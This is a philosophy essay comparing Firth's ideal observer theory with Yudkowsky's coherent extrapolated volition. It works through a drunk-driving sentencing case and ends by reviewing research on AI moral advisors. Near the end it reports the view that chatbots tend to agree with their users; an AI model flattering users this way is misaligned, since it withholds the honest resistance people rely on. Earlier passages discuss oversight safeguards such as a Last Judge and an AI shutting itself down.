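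The result for a would-be Stoic may depend on how many times the AI repeats the extrapolation. After the AI has modeled him as slightly less emotional, he might wish to be less emotional still. Yudkowsky discusses a similar regress using the invented word "flongy". You cannot work out what it means by asking what you would mean by it if you were flongier. But you can ask what you would mean by "wisdom" if you knew more and thought faster, then ask again using the answer, and continue until the answer stops changing. The would-be Stoic's answers might keep changing until he had no feelings left. They might also stop changing earlier, because a man with few feelings may have little desire to get rid of the rest.

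A person's volition is very hard to predict if they can't decide whether to be passionate or detached. Yudkowsky notes that uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect hundreds or millions of other decisions.

The wish to feel less usually has a purpose. A father who has just shouted at his son may say he wishes he had no feelings, but he actually wants to stop shouting, and he wants that because he loves his son. If the AI removed his love along with his temper, it would remove his reason for wanting to change. Fred likewise hoped to hate nobody, which is compatible with loving many people. Yudkowsky's list of what he values in humanity includes empathy, laughter and juvenile mischief, though he does not want to impose that list.

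A few real Stoics would also be less of a problem for CEV than for ideal observer theory, which implies that nothing is right or wrong if the ideal observer is indifferent. In CEV, the AI would still have everyone else's wishes to consider if one person's extrapolated self were indifferent.

Under Yudkowsky's tentative rule, wishes count for more when people hold them with stronger emotions, so people who become indifferent, or merely calmer, lose influence. Suppose ninety villagers wished to be less angry, and their extrapolated selves mildly favour letting an exiled thief come home. Ten others are proud of their anger and are still furious with him. If a mild preference counts as 1 and a passionate one as 10, the ten win by 100 to 90. They also benefit from the rule that makes it easier to stop things than to start them, because they want to stop the thief's return. By becoming calmer,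 as they wished, the ninety would hand the decision to the ten. Settled convictions are also supposed to count for more, which might let the ninety win, but Yudkowsky does not explain how to weigh conviction against fury.

Jaffro doubts that the desires of a perfectly rational self have much authority over someone who knows his own weaknesses. For example, a divorced man may know that a calmer version of himself would go to his ex-wife's wedding, but that he would make a scene if he went. The calmer self should probably advise him to send a present instead. Jaffro still thinks that imagining a more rational agent is a useful way for people to criticise themselves.

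### Hatred that people endorse

Fred was an easy case because he was ashamed of his hatred. Suppose instead that he is proud of it. He thinks decent people hate men like Steve, and he hopes his son will hate them too. He also has the facts right, because Steve does hurt people, so more knowledge would not change his mind. If the AI made him more like the person he wished to be, he might hate Steve more.

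Better reasoning might not help either. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, defends judging acts by what a person's idealised self would think, partly because this allows for people being wrong about morality now. This self has full knowledge, perfect logic and no cognitive biases, and the hope is that pressure towards consistency will improve the person's values. A reader commented that adding unlimited empathy would obviously lead to certain results, whereas leaving empathy unchanged could produce a perfectly informed person with none. The post also accepts that if idealised selves disagree about theft, it may be wrong for one person and not for another, and the same would presumably apply to killing Steve.

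Brandt thought that people who had undergone cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that they would choose it mainly because they were already benevolent. If so, a cruel person who went through the same procedure might become well informed but remain cruel.

Yudkowsky refuses to have the programmers tell the AI to ignore hatred, and he defends this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda. He imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligence, regard themselves as nice people, and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. To find their errors, they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. But they might both accept the advice to distrust their present selves, extrapolate what they would want if they knew more, and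 include the whole world. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give the terrorists, who would also write a list of approved emotions if each group wrote its own.

Yudkowsky admits that the result could be terrible, and he calls one such outcome "a real possibility". Perhaps only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation. The other 80%, whom he calls bastards, would be too selfish to vote themselves into hell. But they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also take away the votes of the 20%, or make sure that those people grew up selfish too.

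His safeguards offer only limited protection here. If stopping something takes less agreement than starting it, a horrified 20% might be able to block the torture. But he later wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the whole procedure, and 80% might be strong enough. The AI is also supposed to change course if it predicts that people will be revolted by what it does, but this wouldn't prevent cruelty that people would go on enjoying.

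Yudkowsky's remaining safeguards depend on people. A Last Judge could refuse to approve the outcome, and the programmers could abandon the project before the AI starts for good. The programmers may not adjust the result to suit themselves. If they stop, they may try again from a different starting point, such as an idealised generic human with an initial push toward altruism. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. But he thinks that even after one failure, they should rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

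These checks could prevent a disaster, but they also bring back feelings that Yudkowsky wanted to leave out. A push toward altruism is a feeling the programmers have chosen, and the Last Judge reacts with the uncorrected horror of somebody alive today. Yudkowsky expects that humanity would eventually want a bill of rights against the worst outcomes, but he won't write one because he thinks he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong.

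He expects better because the wish to be a better person seems to exist in every culture. He calls his evidence for this worthless, and notes that we hear less about ordinary people than about the famous cases of kindness that others liked to pass on.

### Which responses deserve authority

Under the tests so far, a feeling survives if the person would still have it or would want to have it. Kauppinen offers a different test in *Fittingness and Idealization*. He is responding to David Enoch, who asked why anyone who thinks our responses determine what is valuable should prefer the responses of an improved self. Such a theorist cannot say that the improved self sees value more accurately, because on this view there is no value independent of our responses.

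David Sobel had given a partial answer for well-being, arguing that an uninformed desire is for an option as the person falsely imagines it, not as it is. But the queasy dinner guest sees the other guests as they are, so this answer gives no reason to set his disgust aside.

Kauppinen starts from the trouble that people get into when they act on their immediate reactions. They end up with results they themselves dislike, such as ill health, garish wallpaper, a broken marriage or a distrustful community. So they learn to discount some reactions and defer to others. A point of view has authority if taking it up is the most reliable way to avoid this trouble.

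The corrections people need depend on the problem. They need information, foresight and consistent desires to look after their own long-term interests, and the taste of an experienced, unprejudiced critic to avoid boredom and find lasting pleasure in art. Kauppinen tentatively suggests that to avoid conflict with others, they need the viewpoint of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator whose emotions are otherwise normal.

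On this account, information matters because it saves people from mistakes such as choosing a drink that doesn't quench their thirst. Picturing the other guests' intestines solves no problem and creates a new one, so the disgust it causes has no authority. The wish to feel less has authority where feeling less would prevent trouble, as it would for a man who keeps getting into fights in car parks, but much less where it would only make him a worse father.

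Keeping these viewpoints apart also helps with the green shoes. Kauppinen imagines a pop star, Lady Giga, who dresses brilliantly but is mean to her assistants. A good critic would admire her and an impartial spectator would not, and we don't have to choose between them. Similarly, green shoes may really be hideous, in which case the councillor's mistake would be to treat a matter of taste as a reason for a law.

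Kauppinen also distinguishes endorsing an attitude from being glad that someone has it. If you could save a hundred dissidents by admiring Kim Jong-un, an impartial spectator would be glad for you to admire him. But admiring people involves wanting to be like them, and the spectator would not want you to behave like Kim. Similarly, hatred might keep a village fighting an invader, and a spectator could be glad of that without endorsing what hatred makes people want to do to prisoners.

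The proud version of Fred can therefore keep the hatred he approves of only if people with competing aims could live together while acting on feelings like his, and they probably could not. This is an advantage over a procedure that would keep the hatred because Fred wants to keep it.

The hardest case for Kauppinen is a large majority that hates a small, powerless minority and may have lived comfortably with its hatred for three hundred years. Kauppinen can reply that moral evaluation is supposed to avoid conflict robustly, whatever people happen to want, and that this peace depends on the minority happening to be weak. But he began with problems that people themselves recognize, and a contented member of the majority may not see this dependence as a problem. That person might change their mind if they thought their grandchildren could end up in the minority, or if they already cared a little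 about the people in it.

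## One dispute judged by both methods

A man drives home drunk and kills a woman crossing the road. Her widower wants him to suffer. The driver's mother begs the court for mercy. The widower's neighbour heard the crash but does not care what happens to anyone involved. The judge can send the driver to prison for ten years, or for four years followed by treatment for his drinking.

### What Firth's observer has left to react with

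Firth's observer cannot have particular emotions, meaning emotions that depend on who somebody is. The widower has read about other drunk drivers and wanted them punished, but he never lay awake hoping they were in pain. He lies awake hoping it of this driver because the dead woman was his wife, so his extra hatred is particular. The mother's love is particular too, since she has never written to a court for anybody else's son.

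The observer still has many emotions to react with after both feelings are removed. Part of the widower's anger is at anyone who drinks five pints and drives, and part of the mother's feeling is pity for any frightened man who cannot undo what he has done. The observer could have both of these general emotions. It could also feel sorry for anyone who loses a wife this way, and want people to be able to cross the road safely.

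The feelings the observer cannot share still matter as facts about the case. It knows how the widower will feel if he meets the driver in a supermarket in five years, and that the mother is seventy-four and may not live to see her son released. A normal person who imagined these things vividly would probably give them some weight.

The neighbour is a harder case for Firth than the other two. He favours nobody and has no feelings about anyone involved, so in this case he is already as disinterested and dispassionate as Firth requires. If he learned every fact about the crash and still did not care, he would still meet both definitions. To rule him out, Firth has to rely on his other requirements, that the observer has a vivid imagination and is otherwise normal, because a normal man who really pictured a woman dying outside his house would probably care.

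The observer would presumably disapprove of the drunk driving, but the length of the sentence is harder to judge. General anger would support ten years and general pity four, and Firth gives no way to weigh them except by what a normal person would feel if they knew and imagined everything. Campbell also complains that Firth does not say how many ideal observers there are. If there are several and only some disapprove of the ten-year sentence, it is neither wrong nor right under Firth's schema, because all of them must disapprove for it to be wrong and all must approve for it to be right.

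### The same three people under extrapolated volition

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI starts with all three people's current feelings and works out what would remain of those feelings after the corrections.

Suppose the widower believes that the driver tried to get away, when in fact the driver rang for an ambulance and held the woman's hand until it came. The widower has also told his daughter that he doesn't want to spend the rest of his life hating somebody. Once his belief is corrected and this wish is taken into account, most of his hatred goes, though he still thinks four years is too short.

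The mother believes her son made one terrible mistake, but it was the third time that month he had driven drunk. She has made excuses for him since he was fifteen and wishes she could stop. If she knew about the other times and stopped making excuses, she would still love him and want the shorter sentence, but less desperately, and she would no longer want him to keep his licence.

The neighbour has not thought about the case. Suppose treatment would do more than six extra years in prison to stop this man driving drunk again. If the neighbour knew this, he would mildly favour the shorter sentence, because his children use the same road.

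Yudkowsky gives no formula for measuring agreement, so the numbers in this table and the rule for acting on them are invented for illustration. The numbers run from −10, for passionate opposition to a proposal, to 10, for passionate support. Under the rule, the AI acts on a proposal only if total support is at least three times total opposition.

| | Shorter sentence, before | Shorter sentence, after | Lifelong driving ban, before | Lifelong driving ban, after |
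|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widower | −10 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Driver's mother | 10 | 6 | −3 | 5 |
| Neighbour | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Support against opposition | 10 to 10 | 9 to 2 | 8 to 3 | 16 to 0 |
| Enough agreement to act? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Before the corrections, the three people do not agree enough on either proposal. Afterwards they agree on both.

The result changes if the widower thinks that a decent husband would hate this man until he died, and is proud that he does. Learning about the ambulance softens him a little, but he has no wish to hate less, so his −2 on the shorter sentence becomes −8. It then has 9 in favor and 8 against, which is not enough, so the AI leaves the sentence unchanged. Even −4 would have blocked the reduction. The driving ban still goes through, because the widower supports it as strongly as before.

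The driver is missing from the table, although his wishes would count, like those of everyone else alive. The dead woman is missing because Yudkowsky's procedure begins with the wishes of people now living, so she counts only through what they want for her sake. Firth's observer could react directly to what she lost, even if nobody were left to miss her.

### Removing feelings or correcting them

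Firth's definition of the ideal observer excludes the widower's hatred, whether or not he wants to keep it. Under CEV, the hatred shrinks only as far as the facts and his own wishes reduce it, so his pride in it can change the outcome.

That makes Firth's method look safer, but his definitions would permit a general wish that every criminal suffer horribly. The corrections in CEV might weaken that wish, though not in a person who endorsed it.

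Yudkowsky does use something like Firth's test, at an earlier stage. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky replies that he will delete people's own names from any advice they give him about what a superintelligence should do, and look only at the general policy that remains. If the widower advised giving himself power over the driver, Yudkowsky would read this as advice to give such power to anyone whose wife has been killed. The widower might not want that policy if his own brother had been driving.

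So Yudkowsky removes names from advice about how to design the AI, but leaves them in the wishes the AI extrapolates. Firth achieves impartiality with a judge who has no favourites, whereas CEV lets everyone have favourites but gives nobody's wishes extra weight because of who they are. Yudkowsky even dislikes the idea of giving more weight to wise and kind people, which he thinks smacks of disenfranchisement.

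### Whether a mother's love should count

Firth's observer can approve of the driver's mother, even though it cannot love him as she does. It might think well of her for begging and badly of a judge who gave in because she was an old friend. Her love is a reason for her to plead, but it is not a reason for the court to agree.

In the table, by contrast, her love has a direct effect. If she had died the year before, support for the shorter sentence would fall from 9 to 3, and with the widower still at −2, the AI would no longer favour it. It seems unfair for a man to lose his chance of a shorter sentence because his mother is dead.

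A defender of CEV can point out that one mother's wishes would carry little weight among those of billions of people, and can also cite Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should use only the desires people would want it to use. The mother might agree, on reflection, that courts should not be gentler with men whose mothers are alive. The AI would then discount her plea for much the same reason Firth would, but it would be following her own judgement about which of her feelings should count.

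Some philosophers think it is a mistake to discount such love at all. Cottingham, in *The ethical credentials of partiality*, argues that people find value in the first place through their own commitments and attachments. He doubts that a detached spectator would see every life as mattering equally. His example is Gerard, a talentless football hooligan whose ambition is to drink a lot of beer and, on a good night, kick some heads in. If Gerard walks under a bus, Cottingham sees no obvious reason why an impartial spectator should think the world has lost anything. The people close to him, perhaps relatives who have no one else, would see a loss.

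Similarly, if Cottingham is right, the drunk driver's mother may understand something about his life that an impartial judge would miss.

This objection is stronger against a spectator who ranks people by their talents than against Firth's observer, which knows what the driver means to his mother and can imagine both how she feels and his life as he lives it. But Cottingham is right that impartiality alone would not make the observer care about the driver.

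### What each theory is for

If every ideal observer would disapprove of the ten-year sentence, then according to Firth's theory it is wrong, and the widower is mistaken if he thinks otherwise. Yudkowsky does not treat agreement among people's extrapolated wishes as the final test of what is right, since he would refuse to help people get certain things even if those wishes agreed. He thinks an AI following CEV could properly refuse too.

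This limits how far the two theories conflict. Firth wanted to explain what it is for an act to be right, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to decide what a superintelligence should do when its makers might be wrong about that. Someone could accept both theories and think the superintelligence should act on people's agreed wishes, even though those wishes might sometimes be for something wrong.

A closer rival to Firth's theory is the moral theory on LessWrong based on each person's own extrapolated volition. Under that theory, the longer sentence could be right for the widower and wrong for the driver's mother, a result Firth's definition was meant to rule out.

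Neither Firth nor Yudkowsky offers the judge a method for sentencing. Kawall wants people to use whatever methods help them judge well, so the judge could discuss the case with colleagues who might notice a bias she has missed.

Yudkowsky thinks extrapolated humanity should choose a small set of background rules and not manage the details of people's lives. His example of a background rule in today's world is that people age, grow weaker and die. An AI that set only such rules might stop cars from killing people but leave the sentencing of drivers to the courts.

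### When there is no reaction or no agreement

If the ideal observer has no reaction to either sentence, then neither is right or wrong, and Firth offers no further procedure for deciding between them. That may be acceptable for small differences, since few people think that nine years could be right and nine years and a month wrong. It would be much harder to accept that the drunk driving itself was neither right nor wrong.

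In CEV, a lack of agreement is a possible answer. Yudkowsky would let the AI make a limited search for agreement, without forcing people's wishes to agree. It could extrapolate people somewhat further and, if that failed, take the steps in a different order. If that failed too, it should conclude that humanity does not seem to want anything in particular. If people's wishes were too confused to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

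Leaving a question open is not neutral, however. The judge has to sentence the driver on Tuesday whatever the AI does. If the AI stays out, the sentence will depend on existing law. The widower will get what he wants in a country where the usual sentence is ten years, and the mother will get what she wants in one where it is four.

### An advisor without feelings

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that has no emotions and advises each user according to that user's own principles. In their first example, somebody wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish from a particular bin goes, and the advisor would find out. For harder questions, it would ask what the user considers right in various situations, work out rules from the answers and apply them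 later.

They call the advisor dispassionate "exactly like Firth's ideal observer", meaning that no emotion affects it, including love and compassion. This goes further than Firth, who excluded only particular emotions. But the advisor can do without emotions because it does not have to approve of anything, only work out what follows from the values its user supplies. In their version, Firth's requirement that the observer be otherwise normal applies to the user and the software together.

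Suppose the widower and the driver's mother each consult such an advisor, and the neighbour does not. The widower asks what sentence he should call for in his statement to the court. He has told his advisor that the same crime should get the same punishment, whoever the victim is. It finds that he thought five years was fair for a drunk driver who killed a stranger in the next town, so it advises him not to ask for ten. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor favours particular people only if its user instructs it to. The driver's mother has done so by telling hers that family comes first, so it helps her write a better plea.

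The advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It can therefore show the widower that he is being inconsistent, but it can't settle his dispute with the mother. Firth's theory is supposed to give one answer for everybody, and in CEV the AI looks for wishes that people share.

The advisor might still change its users. Giubilini and Savulescu describe a person who wants to do as much good as possible and learns that this means giving away half their income. The person might settle for giving a third, or might decide that their principles were too demanding. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and judgements about cases the search for reflective equilibrium. The widower could do the same and ask for five years. But he could also decide that he doesn't believe in equal punishment after all, and the advisor would then help him ask for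 ten.

The same software would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore have moral experts set basic limits, so that it never advised anyone to kill or steal. If the widower wanted to run the driver over, it would not help him plan it. They admit that killing or stealing is occasionally justified, but think such cases are too rare to make the advisor useless. Yudkowsky kept such limits out of CEV for fear of getting them wrong, but a mistake matters less in an advisor, since the user can ignore its advice.

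Giubilini and Savulescu also answer the objection that morality needs emotion. They say that emotions give people quick answers when they have no time to work things out, and draw attention to things that matter morally. Disgust at a drunk shouting on a bus does both, but people also feel disgust at harmless things. The advisor could serve both purposes with less bias.

They concede that an advisor without feelings cannot do everything emotions do. If approving of something is itself an emotional response, as Hume thought, then users need feelings to accept the advice. They also need feelings to act on it.

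The advisor could at least warn users about their state of mind. Giubilini and Savulescu mention a study that linked low blood glucose to aggression between spouses, and a contact lens under development that measures glucose. A future advisor might tell the widower to eat before he writes to the court. This would help with anger caused by hunger, but most of his anger has other causes.

### Advice from chatbots

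In 2017 the closest thing to a moral advisor was an app for finding restaurants with humanely raised meat. In 2024 Giubilini, Savulescu and three colleagues published a paper on language models personalised for moral improvement, which *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) cites. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) still treats Giubilini and Savulescu's original proposal as the founding model, and describes an attempt to build an advisor from several language models.

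People have begun asking ordinary chatbots for moral advice, which worries Richter (2026) in *Limitations of Computational Morality* because nobody designed chatbots for that purpose. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, but people need some resistance to develop good judgement. A chatbot might help the widower word his letter when a good friend might tell him that he is becoming somebody his wife would not have liked. Giubilini and Savulescu's design is less open to this objection because it can give unwelcome advice, but it too takes its principles from the user.

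Richter also objects that these systems have ethical assumptions of their own, which users may not notice. He cites research suggesting that recent versions of ChatGPT give rather utilitarian answers. If so, a widower who thinks he is getting advice based on his own values may be getting advice based on the system's assumptions.

How much this matters depends on whether people follow the advice. Shryock (2025) reports in *People are skeptical of AI’s role in moral decision-making, study finds* that people preferred human advisers even when an AI gave identical advice. But Wolff found that AI advice influenced people's choices about as much as human advice did. Wolff's first study used nine dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Advice based on moral rules made people more likely to follow those rules, while utilitarian advice had little effect, whether the advice came from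 an AI or a human. The two findings are compatible because people can be swayed by an adviser they say they do not want.

People who hand over their moral decisions may also get worse at making them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) discuss this risk in *Rage against the authority machines*, and Richter expects critical thinking about moral questions to wither. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some critics therefore want an advisor that asks questions and challenges assumptions instead of giving verdicts. Such an advisor could ask the widower what he hopes to feel the day after the sentencing.

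It is also hard to tell whether a language model does this well. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the ethical competence of such models between 2020 and 2025, and found that the tests mostly checked whether a model's answers matched human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios, which may not be enough for real use. Such a test would be especially hard to mark in the drunk driver's case, because the widower, the mother and the neighbour would each give a different answer.
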